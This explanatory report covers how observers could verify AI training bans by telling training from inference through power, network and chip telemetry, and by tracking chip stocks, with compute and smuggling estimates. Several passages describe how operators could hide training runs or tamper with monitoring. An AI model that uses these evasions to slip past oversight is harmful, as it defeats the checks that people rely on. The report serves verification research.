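# Telling prohibited AI training from permitted inference by remote observation

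## What the observer is trying to tell apart

Some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would forbid large training runs but allow existing models to stay in use. A training run is a computation that creates or alters an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Both happen in the same kind of building and on the same AI chips (graphics processors, or GPUs, and similar hardware). So a government that has signed such an agreement can't check a rival's compliance just by counting its chips. It has to find out what the chips are doing, which the rival may want to hide.

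Arms controllers call this kind of checking verification. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists the split of computing power between training and inference among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. How well they could verify this split depends on what the two computations physically involve and how close the observer can get.

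### The two computations

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in matrices. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. The chips multiply these numbers by the matrices, layer by layer, to produce a probability for each possible next token. This computation is called a forward pass. Inference consists of forward passes and does not change the weights.

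Training begins with the same forward pass, on text where the software already has the correct next token. The software compares the prediction with that token and computes an error. In the backward pass, the chips work from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. These results are called gradients. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with new text.

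The size of either computation is a number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind researchers, derives the standard counts. In a forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size for every matrix, because one product yields the gradients for the weights and another carries the error back to the preceding layer. That adds 4 FLOP. Hence:

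- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule leaves out most of the computation for attention, which relates tokens to one another. In a large model, this computation dominates only when texts exceed about 64,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models route each token through a fraction of the weights, and only that fraction counts.

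If every operation used the same energy, training would take three times as much energy per token as inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the extra work of the backward pass as a physical constraint on disguising training, since no software trick can remove the energy it requires. The ratio is hard to use from a distance, though, because a power meter measures energy per second and doesn't count tokens. A chip that switches from inference to training at full load processes about a third as many tokens per hour but may draw much the same power. Total computation doesn't separate the two either, because inference can add up to as much as a training run. Llama 3 70B, for example, reaches 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in ordinary use after processing 45 trillion tokens. The threefold difference becomes informative mainly when the operator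 has declared how much text the site served, because the observer can then check whether the energy used is too high for that amount. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related check, in which sensors estimate a site's total computation and inspectors confirm that the declared jobs add up to it.

Text generation complicates the ratio further, because inference has two phases with different demands. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, and their speed is limited by arithmetic. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each. Eric Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, notes that every decode step loads the full weights from memory and does little computation per byte loaded. For a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per weight, each step moves 140 gigabytes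 to perform 140 billion FLOP for a single user. Operators reduce this overhead by generating text for many users together, so that the chips load the weights once per step for the whole group. On the Google chips used in the textbook's examples, arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 240 tokens at a time. Below that, a generated token uses more energy than its 2 FLOP per parameter would suggest, and the three-to-one ratio can shrink or vanish.

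### Why training ties the chips together

The clearest physical difference between training and inference is how much the chips depend on one another. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, part of How To Scale Your Model, works through an example of training Llama 3 70B on 18,823 Google chips. Each step uses a batch of 16 million tokens, so each chip computes gradients from only about 850 tokens. Because the update has to reflect the whole batch, the chips add their gradients together, one number for each of the 70 billion weights, before any weight changes.

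Limited memory also creates traffic between chips. The usual training method stores each parameter along with two running averages for it, which takes 10 bytes in total. A chip with 96 gigabytes of memory can therefore hold about 9 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 700 gigabytes, so engineers split it across chips, and each chip fetches the parts it lacks from the others as the computation reaches each layer.

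At half of the chips' peak speed, the run in this example takes about 17 days. Dividing 15 trillion tokens by 16 million gives some 940,000 updates, or one every 1.6 seconds, each of which involves the entire machine. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives this frequent exchange as the reason developers like to put all the machines for a conventional run in a single building. (Methods exist for training at scattered sites that exchange updates only occasionally, at some cost in extra computation.)

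For inference, one copy of the same model's weights fits on two of those 96-gigabyte chips, with some room left for users' text. The two chips constantly exchange intermediate results, but they don't need to communicate with the pair next to them, which is answering other users' questions. Thousands of chips doing inference can therefore work as many small, independent groups, whereas in training they all work in step. Larger models need more chips per copy, so heavy traffic within a group of chips is only weak evidence of training. Traffic that repeatedly connects chips across the whole site is stronger evidence.

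The same contrast can show up in the electricity supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes each training step as a high-power computation phase followed by a low-power communication phase, a cycle that repeats about once a second. Chatbot requests arrive at random and join or leave the queue at every step, which blurs any such cycle.

All of these are side effects. A computation is training if it keeps changing the weights in memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates direct monitoring of those changes as feasible within about three years. Such monitoring would require access to the chips' memory, so a distant observer has to infer the changes from rhythm, traffic or heat. The same paper rejects the popular idea that training can be identified by a need for more precise numbers than inference,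 because developers have already trained large models with low-precision numbers. Some computations also combine training and inference, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts for long stretches before any update to its weights.

### Who would be watching, and why

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full draft text of a training ban, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the compute used to train Llama 3 70B, but people could keep using today's models. Chips would stay in operation under monitoring, and the drafters write that this monitoring starts with determining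 whether a chip is running inference on an existing model or training a new one.

The draft relies this heavily on the distinction because it is designed for a halt that begins before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. The drafters concede that once such a model exists, telling training from inference would no longer be enough, and governments would have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures.

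An agreement of this kind gives the observer a written rule and a partner who has accepted some checking. An observer who suspects a violation can respond with questions, a challenge inspection or sanctions. The MIRI draft also lets the parties disrupt a dangerous project if those measures fail.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a harsher arrangement that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power watches the others' AI projects, mostly by espionage, and threatens to sabotage any that looks like a bid for dominance. The sabotage could range from covert tampering with a training run to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. Strategists dispute whether such a standoff would be stable. The immediate difficulty for the observer is that no numerical threshold defines what is forbidden, and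 the state making the threat decides for itself what counts as destabilizing.

Even so, MAIM depends on states making much the same distinction. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to avoid attacking data centres that merely run consumer services, and they suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that decisions don't rest on espionage alone. If a rival refuses inspections, a state may have to decide whether to attack when its evidence is weakest, and it may have little time. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask that a warning come before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and the 17-day run above shows how short that period could be for a violator with enough chips.

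Under either arrangement, the observer has to check two things, which Parshall calls completeness and correctness. Completeness means that every chip capable of training a model is accounted for, and correctness means that the chips do what their owner has declared. At a declared site, a data centre whose existence and use the owner has reported, the observer checks correctness. A covert site, which the owner has hidden, is a failure of completeness, and the observer has to find it before checking what it runs.

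### Three degrees of distance

Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by whose agreement they need. Sorting them by distance from the chip gives nearly the same divisions.

National technical means, a term from arms control, are observations that a state makes without the other side's consent. The MIRI draft uses the term for satellites, aircraft, thermal imaging, intercepted signals and cyber operations, and Wasil and colleagues add customs records, financial transactions, informants and electricity-grid data obtained by spying. The observed state doesn't have to do anything, though a treaty can oblige it not to interfere, an idea that Wasil and colleagues take from the US–Russian START agreements. These methods are best at showing that a large facility exists and roughly how big it is. An observer can estimate the FLOP performed at a site from an estimate of the energy entering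 it, but that total doesn't show which computation used them. Wasil and colleagues accept that national technical means have limited ability to detect software-level violations.

With consent, the observer can install sensors inside the building, such as a network tap, which copies or records the data passing between machines, or a power meter clamped around a supply cable. The state must admit foreign equipment, leave it alone, and accept some risk that the readings leak commercial or military secrets. For many checks it must also declare what the site is doing, so that inspectors have a claim to test. Kimpson and colleagues favour power meters because the meters can work without trust in the operator's staff or hardware. They say network taps do require that trust. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about taps because both sides could vet the devices together, but they expect the strongest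 versions to need redesigned hardware next to the chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, add-on devices can attest to energy use and communication patterns but not to the content of the computation.

Modern chips already produce telemetry, a running record of their power draw, temperature, memory use and so on. They could also provide attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of what they are or what they have run. The obstacle is that the suspect owns the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that current GPUs offer little telemetry an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced adversary can modify or virtualize them. Software alone cannot guarantee either of the two conditions that Rahman and Tajdari set as the minimum: the operator must be unable to switch off or alter the readings, and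 unable to feed invented ones into the monitor's channel.

The observed state would therefore have to use chips with protections that its rival also trusts, and the countries that make chips would have to agree to build them. Millions of chips without such protections are already in use. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give the fullest view of any method, but they warn that insecure chips might need replacing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports widely differing expert views on whether such features are feasible between states. The optimists speak of reaching production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists think it can't be done. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would start with ongoing physical access to the chips, and on-chip mechanisms would take over some of the work if they mature.

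### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive, or false alarm, is an alarm raised when no prohibited training took place. Kimpson and colleagues say that their power meter detects a periodic schedule, so other work with a similar cycle will set it off. For example, if thousands of chips in a data centre run a physics simulation, computing in step and swapping results every second, the meter could flag it as training. If an agreement prohibits only training above a compute threshold, an alarm can be false even when the detector correctly identifies training, because the run may be below the threshold.

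A false negative is prohibited training that raises no alarm. For example, an operator might vary the amount of work in each training step until the meter readings no longer show a regular pattern, and the observer would mistake the training for ordinary chatbot traffic.

For a given detector, reducing one error usually increases the other. Rahman and Tajdari's software reports a probability that a chip is training, and the user chooses the threshold for an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert runs to set a low threshold and accept more false positives, and a cloud company to set a high one to avoid accusing legitimate customers. A state that has threatened sabotage may attack a site that was only serving users if its threshold is low, or miss the project it meant to deter if its threshold is high.

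## Stating the ban so that it can be observed

The wording of a ban determines what counts as a violation, and so it determines part of the error rate before anyone installs a sensor. Current proposals use four kinds of rule. A FLOP threshold forbids training runs above a certain size. An inference-only rule forbids all training at the sites it covers. A cap on research compute allows training but limits the share of a developer's chips that may work on making AI more capable. A duty to declare allows even very large runs if the developer reports them. For example, a data centre that spends a weekend adapting an existing model to legal documents would break an inference-only rule but probably none of the others.

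### From FLOP to megawatts

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. The agreement sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training a model gets after the main run.

An observer can't see FLOP, so these numbers have to be converted into chips and electricity. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the 16-bit peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Suppose it also draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days.

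| Size of run | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 million | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban in the MIRI draft) | 29,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 MW |
| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 2,900 | 100 | 140 kW |
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 290 | 10 | 14 kW |

A load of 140 megawatts is roughly what 100,000 American homes use, and it needs a high-voltage connection and large buildings. A 1.4-megawatt load fits in a few dozen racks. If the operator runs those racks inside a 140-megawatt site that otherwise serves chatbot users, the prohibited run uses 1% of the site's power.

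The threshold also fixes how much energy a run uses, but not how much power it draws, which depends on how long the run lasts. A violator could spread 10^24 FLOP over a year, using about 80 chips and 110 kilowatts. So a ban at 10^26 FLOP leaves outside observers something large to look for, while a ban at 10^24 depends mostly on knowing where the chips are.

The MIRI draft deals with this by also forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, together outside monitored facilities. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Under this rule, inspectors who find 200 unregistered chips in a warehouse don't have to prove what the chips were computing.

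The conversion is rough even when nobody cheats. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, but the speed above gives 18 days. Their figure implies around 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, which an H100 can sustain only with lower-precision numbers. An observer who counts the chips correctly can still misjudge the FLOP by a factor of two or three.

The drafters chose a threshold so low that training runs near it are hard to detect. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that capable models already sit just above the threshold. They put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little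 over four years. The draft restricts algorithm research partly because the threshold would otherwise have to keep falling, which would make the runs harder and harder to find.

A FLOP threshold is also hard to check by observation because it applies to a total. An observer who sees 1,000 chips training on one day hasn't yet found a violation. The training has to continue for 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, or the observer has to connect it with work on the same model elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a violator could divide a large run among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would need a month to reach a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a single site could reach 10^24 in six days.

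### Reporting a run instead of forbidding it

A duty to declare training requires the same calculations as a ban, but detecting training is less serious. An observer who detects it first checks for a matching declaration and, if there isn't one, can then ask the developer about it. According to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since rescinded, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and California uses compute and revenue thresholds together to decide which developers must meet transparency requirements.

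*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a version for mutually suspicious states. One of its sample treaty rules requires developers to report AI systems both during and after training. They would give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The commitment fixes the weights without revealing them, so inspectors can later test whether a model on the site's chips is one that the developer reported. Another sample rule requires approval of a system before anyone uses it, even inside the company.

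A developer that wants to hide a training run can leave it out of its declaration, so the observer still has to find undeclared runs of the relevant size. That is again far easier with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than with one of 10^24. A declaration does give the observer a specific claim that later evidence can contradict.

### Capping research compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, propose limiting AI research as a whole. Their "capabilities" category would cover all compute that helps make AI more capable: experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training better models, and any inference that serves these purposes. It would also cover compute for work that improves both safety and capability.

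Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, when and on which chips it ran, which model and data it used, and whether its output feeds into training. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly sampled projects classed as non-capabilities work. A third-party auditor would check the result.

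Before any slowdown, the company in their example uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. After the shift, it uses 20% for capabilities in total and 51% for customers. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop of AI rapidly improving AI, by about a year. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow that explosion about sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

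This is the hardest of the four rules to observe remotely. A chip does the same physical work whether it generates code for a paying customer or for the company's own researchers. Only records and auditors can establish who requested the code and what happens to it. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, and they consider their baseline method too weak to verify a slowdown under pressure. They think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with 100,000 chips could misreport 6,000 of them, enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP every five days. The disclosures could show that a company had slowed its research, but they couldn't be used to enforce the MIRI threshold.

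Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every other restriction needs this accounting anyway, because the obvious way to cheat on any of them is to use unmonitored chips. Lifland also objects to delaying only training runs, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay. This "software overhang" could produce a sudden jump when training resumed, or a rival could steal the algorithms.

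Another way to slow research is to restrict which models may do it. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) considers requiring companies to use models several months old for AI research. It finds a compute cap similarly good or slightly better, and treats combining the two as ideal. An observer enforcing such a lag would need to identify the model on each chip as well as the purpose of the work.

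### Work that blurs the line

Frontier developers do several kinds of work that are partly training and partly inference, or that achieve with inference what a training ban is meant to prevent. Measurements of each one's share of compute are hard to find. The percentages in Dean and Larsen's proposal are invented for illustration, and they don't list reinforcement learning, synthetic data or fine-tuning separately.

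Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for a sensor, because the weights change only after the model has generated many attempts and software has scored them. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation is a quarter of the total if the developer trains once on every generated token. If the software keeps only one attempt in four, generation takes 8 FLOP for every 6 of training, which is more than half of the total.

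Generation takes an even larger share of chip time, because chips producing text one token at a time often leave much of their arithmetic capacity idle. Suppose they run at a fifth of the FLOP per second that they reach in training. Even if the developer discards none of the text, the chips spend ten hours generating for every six hours training, and a sensor that reports inference during those ten hours is correct.

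The two halves of reinforcement learning, generating attempts and updating the weights, can also happen in different places. An attempt of 10,000 tokens fits in tens of kilobytes, so an inference site can send its attempts elsewhere as ordinary text. The return traffic is harder to disguise, because after each update the inference site needs the new weights, about 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Repeated deliveries of that size would be better evidence of reinforcement learning than anything in the site's computation.

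If the ban uses a FLOP threshold, the parties must also decide whether the generated attempts count toward it. In the example where the developer keeps one attempt in four, a run that spends 10^23 FLOP on updates uses about 2.3 × 10^23 in total. Under the MIRI draft's post-training limit, this run would be legal if only the updates count and illegal if the attempts count too. Dean and Larsen class the attempts as internal inference and count them as capabilities work when they serve that purpose.

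Synthetic data, text that one model writes for another to learn from, separates the two stages completely. A 70-billion-parameter model could write 15 trillion tokens, as much text as Llama 3 70B learned from, using about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. All of that compute is inference, and it can happen months before the training run and in another country. Training data can also come from serving customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, 2% of compute serves customers whose conversations the company later trains on. Larsen's list of open problems includes how to limit what a developer gains from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

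Fine-tuning is unambiguously training, but it often uses little compute. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 18 hours on 16 chips. That is about 1/24 of the lowest MIRI threshold, so the draft does not restrict it. An inference-only rule forbids it, so enforcing that rule requires a detector that can catch jobs this small.

When a model is fine-tuned repeatedly, the ban has to define where the compute count begins. Llama 3 70B's original training already exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit, so including it would prohibit any further training of the model. Restarting the count with each job would let a developer avoid the limit by splitting training into several jobs. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training allows roughly 240 billion more tokens for this model, but inspectors could enforce it only if they could recognise the same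 model from one job to the next.

AI agents, models that work through long tasks with tools such as a code editor, may make the distinction between training and inference less useful. An agent can propose a training algorithm, write the code and analyse results through inference alone. It can also improve the software that surrounds a model, which may be only a few hundred lines of text. Testing new training methods takes some training, but small experiments stay far below any FLOP threshold. Scher and colleagues list AI that could automate much of AI development as one kind of model that would force governments to control inference too.

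The choice of rule depends heavily on how close AI is to automating AI R&D. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. But even partial automation would make the MIRI draft's ban on dangerous research harder to enforce. The ban relies on the small number of people able to do such work, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands, whom governments can interview and who can become whistleblowers. Interviews become less informative as AI agents take over the research.

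### The case for inference only

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as establishing that monitored chips run only inference, and only from permitted models. One advantage is that any training at a covered site is a violation, whatever its size, so the observer needn't add up FLOP over months or across sites. This also avoids false alarms over training that turns out to be below the threshold.

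The second attraction is lower cost. The pseudonymous David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that the technical tools aren't ready, so a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Checking that data centres run only inference would let them reopen. A less costly treaty is easier to sign and gives its members less reason to leave.

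Engineers can also make training physically difficult, which is easier than recognising it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside that can carry text but not the gradients of a large training run. How much protection this gives depends on the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 chips working alone would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 226 days to reach 10^24 and 23 days to reach the post-training limit of 10^23.

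*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes other obstacles to training. Wiping the chips' memory every few minutes would erase new weights before they finished arriving. For example, 140 gigabytes take 19 minutes to transfer over a link of one gigabit per second. Recomputing samples of the output could leave less than 0.01% of the traffic available for smuggling out reinforcement-learning attempts. The post argues that any one of several such measures would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around them. That estimate assumes no rapid AI-driven research, which is one of the things a treaty would try to prevent. The hardware is also not ready yet. When Amodo Design, an engineering firm, tried to wipe a rack in an initial test, it took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100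 terabytes untouched.

Cryptography may eventually help with the permitted-model half of the rule. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But a proof about one response doesn't show that the other chips were idle, so inspectors would still have to account for all undeclared computation.

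The most detailed plan of this kind is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. As Lui notes, its verification plan starts with inference only and adds verified training later. Auditors would watch data centres and chip factories, using technology that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts one to two years away. Each side could then be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were in sites it could audit. For a country with a million H100-class chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 15,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over six months or one of 10^24 FLOP in two days.

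### Why not rely on it alone

Lui warns against placing all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification, but does not call it useless or recommend rushing into verifying training. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers it arguably more demanding technically, with the advantage that some training could continue. That could decide whether there is a treaty at all, because if governments can verify only a complete halt, a state that accepts limits but refuses a halt would not sign.

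The harder task may be achievable. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from Oxford's Martin School, finds that with serious effort, states could probably verify rules on both development and deployment in data centres within a few years. One scheme would need purpose-built hardware in the data centres and a separate, mutually verified facility for confidential checks.

A second weakness is that "inference" covers too many activities. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that coarse totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, reveal too little to stop covert development. A site restricted to inference can produce synthetic data or run research agents without breaking that restriction. Detecting this requires checking what the models are asked to do. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing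 AI at the inference stage and found that fifteen of them draw on commercial technology, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

Closer checks also reduce privacy. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, optical taps would let governments read nearly all AI traffic, and only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with a firm promise not to store their data. One of the plan's writers replied that it would still work with a much larger private share. That would mean less surveillance, but inspectors would know less about how the private chips were used.

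Finally, an inference-only rule leaves the chips in place. Larsen relays a criticism by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls such compute "dry tinder" because a state could quickly redirect it if the agreement collapsed. A site with 100,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. If the links between groups of chips were slow, the state would first have to recable the building, and that delay could give the other side more time to respond than any improvement in its sensors would.

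## Finding the chips and the buildings

Every rule in a training ban applies to some set of chips, so an observer needs to know roughly how many chips a country has, and where they are, before working out what they are computing. The observer can track the chips from the factory onwards or look for the buildings that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts more weight on tracking chips, because few companies are involved in supplying them, whereas a state can hide a data centre or spread one training run over many small ones.

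### Keeping a ledger

Chip accounting begins with production records, which give the number of chips made. Sales and shipping records show who received them, and a registry ties each serial number to an owner and an address. Inspectors visit some of the addresses and compare the chips in the racks with the registry. Between visits, security cameras or remote location checks can show whether the chips have been moved.

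Resale is a weak point because the new owner may not report the purchase. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands.

Inspectors can check a good registry with a small random sample. Suppose a registry lists 5 million chips and 2% of them are not at their listed address. Inspectors who draw 150 serial numbers at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, since 0.98^150 is about 0.05. But some missing chips will have failed and been scrapped, so one missing chip is weak evidence of a violation. The sample also can't include chips that were never registered, so inspectors need the production records too.

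Without access to such records, outsiders have to estimate chip numbers from revenue. The research group Epoch AI splits Nvidia's reported revenue by chip model, then uses reported prices to estimate how many of each were sold. Revenue of $3 billion from a chip implies 100,000 units at an average price of $30,000, but only 75,000 at $40,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of most of its 90% intervals is about twice the lower bound.

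Epoch AI counts different chips in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, by Epoch's Josh You (2026), put it at around 20 million by May 2026. That figure is already out of date, because Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* describes as a slowdown from 2023.

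Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch's count, so a registry could cover most of it by signing up five companies. If the same share applied to a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, everyone else would still hold nearly 6 million.

### What a 2% gap is worth

If a country has 5 million chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them, 100,000 are unaccounted for. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, each chip performs about 10^21 FLOP in a 30-day month, so the missing chips could perform about 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for one very large training run a month, or a hundred runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

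This figure is an upper bound because it assumes that all 100,000 chips are working, well connected and doing nothing but training. The count would be the same if they were serving a chatbot or sitting in boxes. The 4.9 million chips that inspectors did find could perform up to 5 × 10^27 FLOP a month, and the registry doesn't show how much of that capacity was used for training either.

A count is much better at ruling out large training runs. If inspectors are confident that a country has at most 1,000 undeclared chips, they can rule out a quick run to 10^26 FLOP, which would take those chips almost eight years. The same chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so the accuracy that the ledger needs depends on the threshold. Revenue-based estimates are far too imprecise for either purpose, because their intervals span a factor of two and only serial numbers can reveal a 2% gap.

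### How many chips have already gone missing

US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, provide a real test of chip accounting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had still received 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

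Epoch reached this figure in two ways. The first totals the chips that indictments and news investigations allege were diverted or went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and divides by a guess at the share of all smuggling these cases represent. Epoch's central guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount for false allegations, a share of 80% would imply about 375,000 H100-equivalents and a share of 10% would imply 3 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from this share, which nobody has measured.

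The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's number, Epoch took part of its model from the think tank, and all three rely on a small body of investigative reporting.

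Searching trade records alone finds very little. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips named in the documents.

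The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, most resembles a treaty inspection. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The missing GPUs, about 50,000, are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s by Epoch's conversion, though Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. An inspector with these two numbers would have a strong reason to ask questions, but wouldn't know whether the chips were in China, in a warehouse or on a ship.

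The table applies the same chip speed to these gaps.

| Gap | H100-equivalents | Most it could compute in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of 5 million chips | 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Megaspeed discrepancy | 111,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Smuggling to China, low estimate | 290,000 | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Smuggling to China, median | 660,000 | 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Smuggling to China, high estimate | 1.6 million | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP |

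The smuggled chips probably belong to many owners, so no single project could use all of them today. A government that wanted to break an agreement could try to gather them.

Smuggling cases also tend to surface late. Epoch notes that catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments, which helps in estimating how much was smuggled but doesn't provide early warning. American officials had put a hold on shipments to one front company long before an indictment made the case public. Prosecutors in that case accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China.

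An agreement signed by China might do better, because selling these chips is currently legal there and the government has no duty to help find them. But the ledger would have to start with China's own declaration. If China declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and the true total were three times as large, both figures would fall within Epoch's range, so that estimate couldn't be used to detect the undercount.

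### Checking location by signal delay

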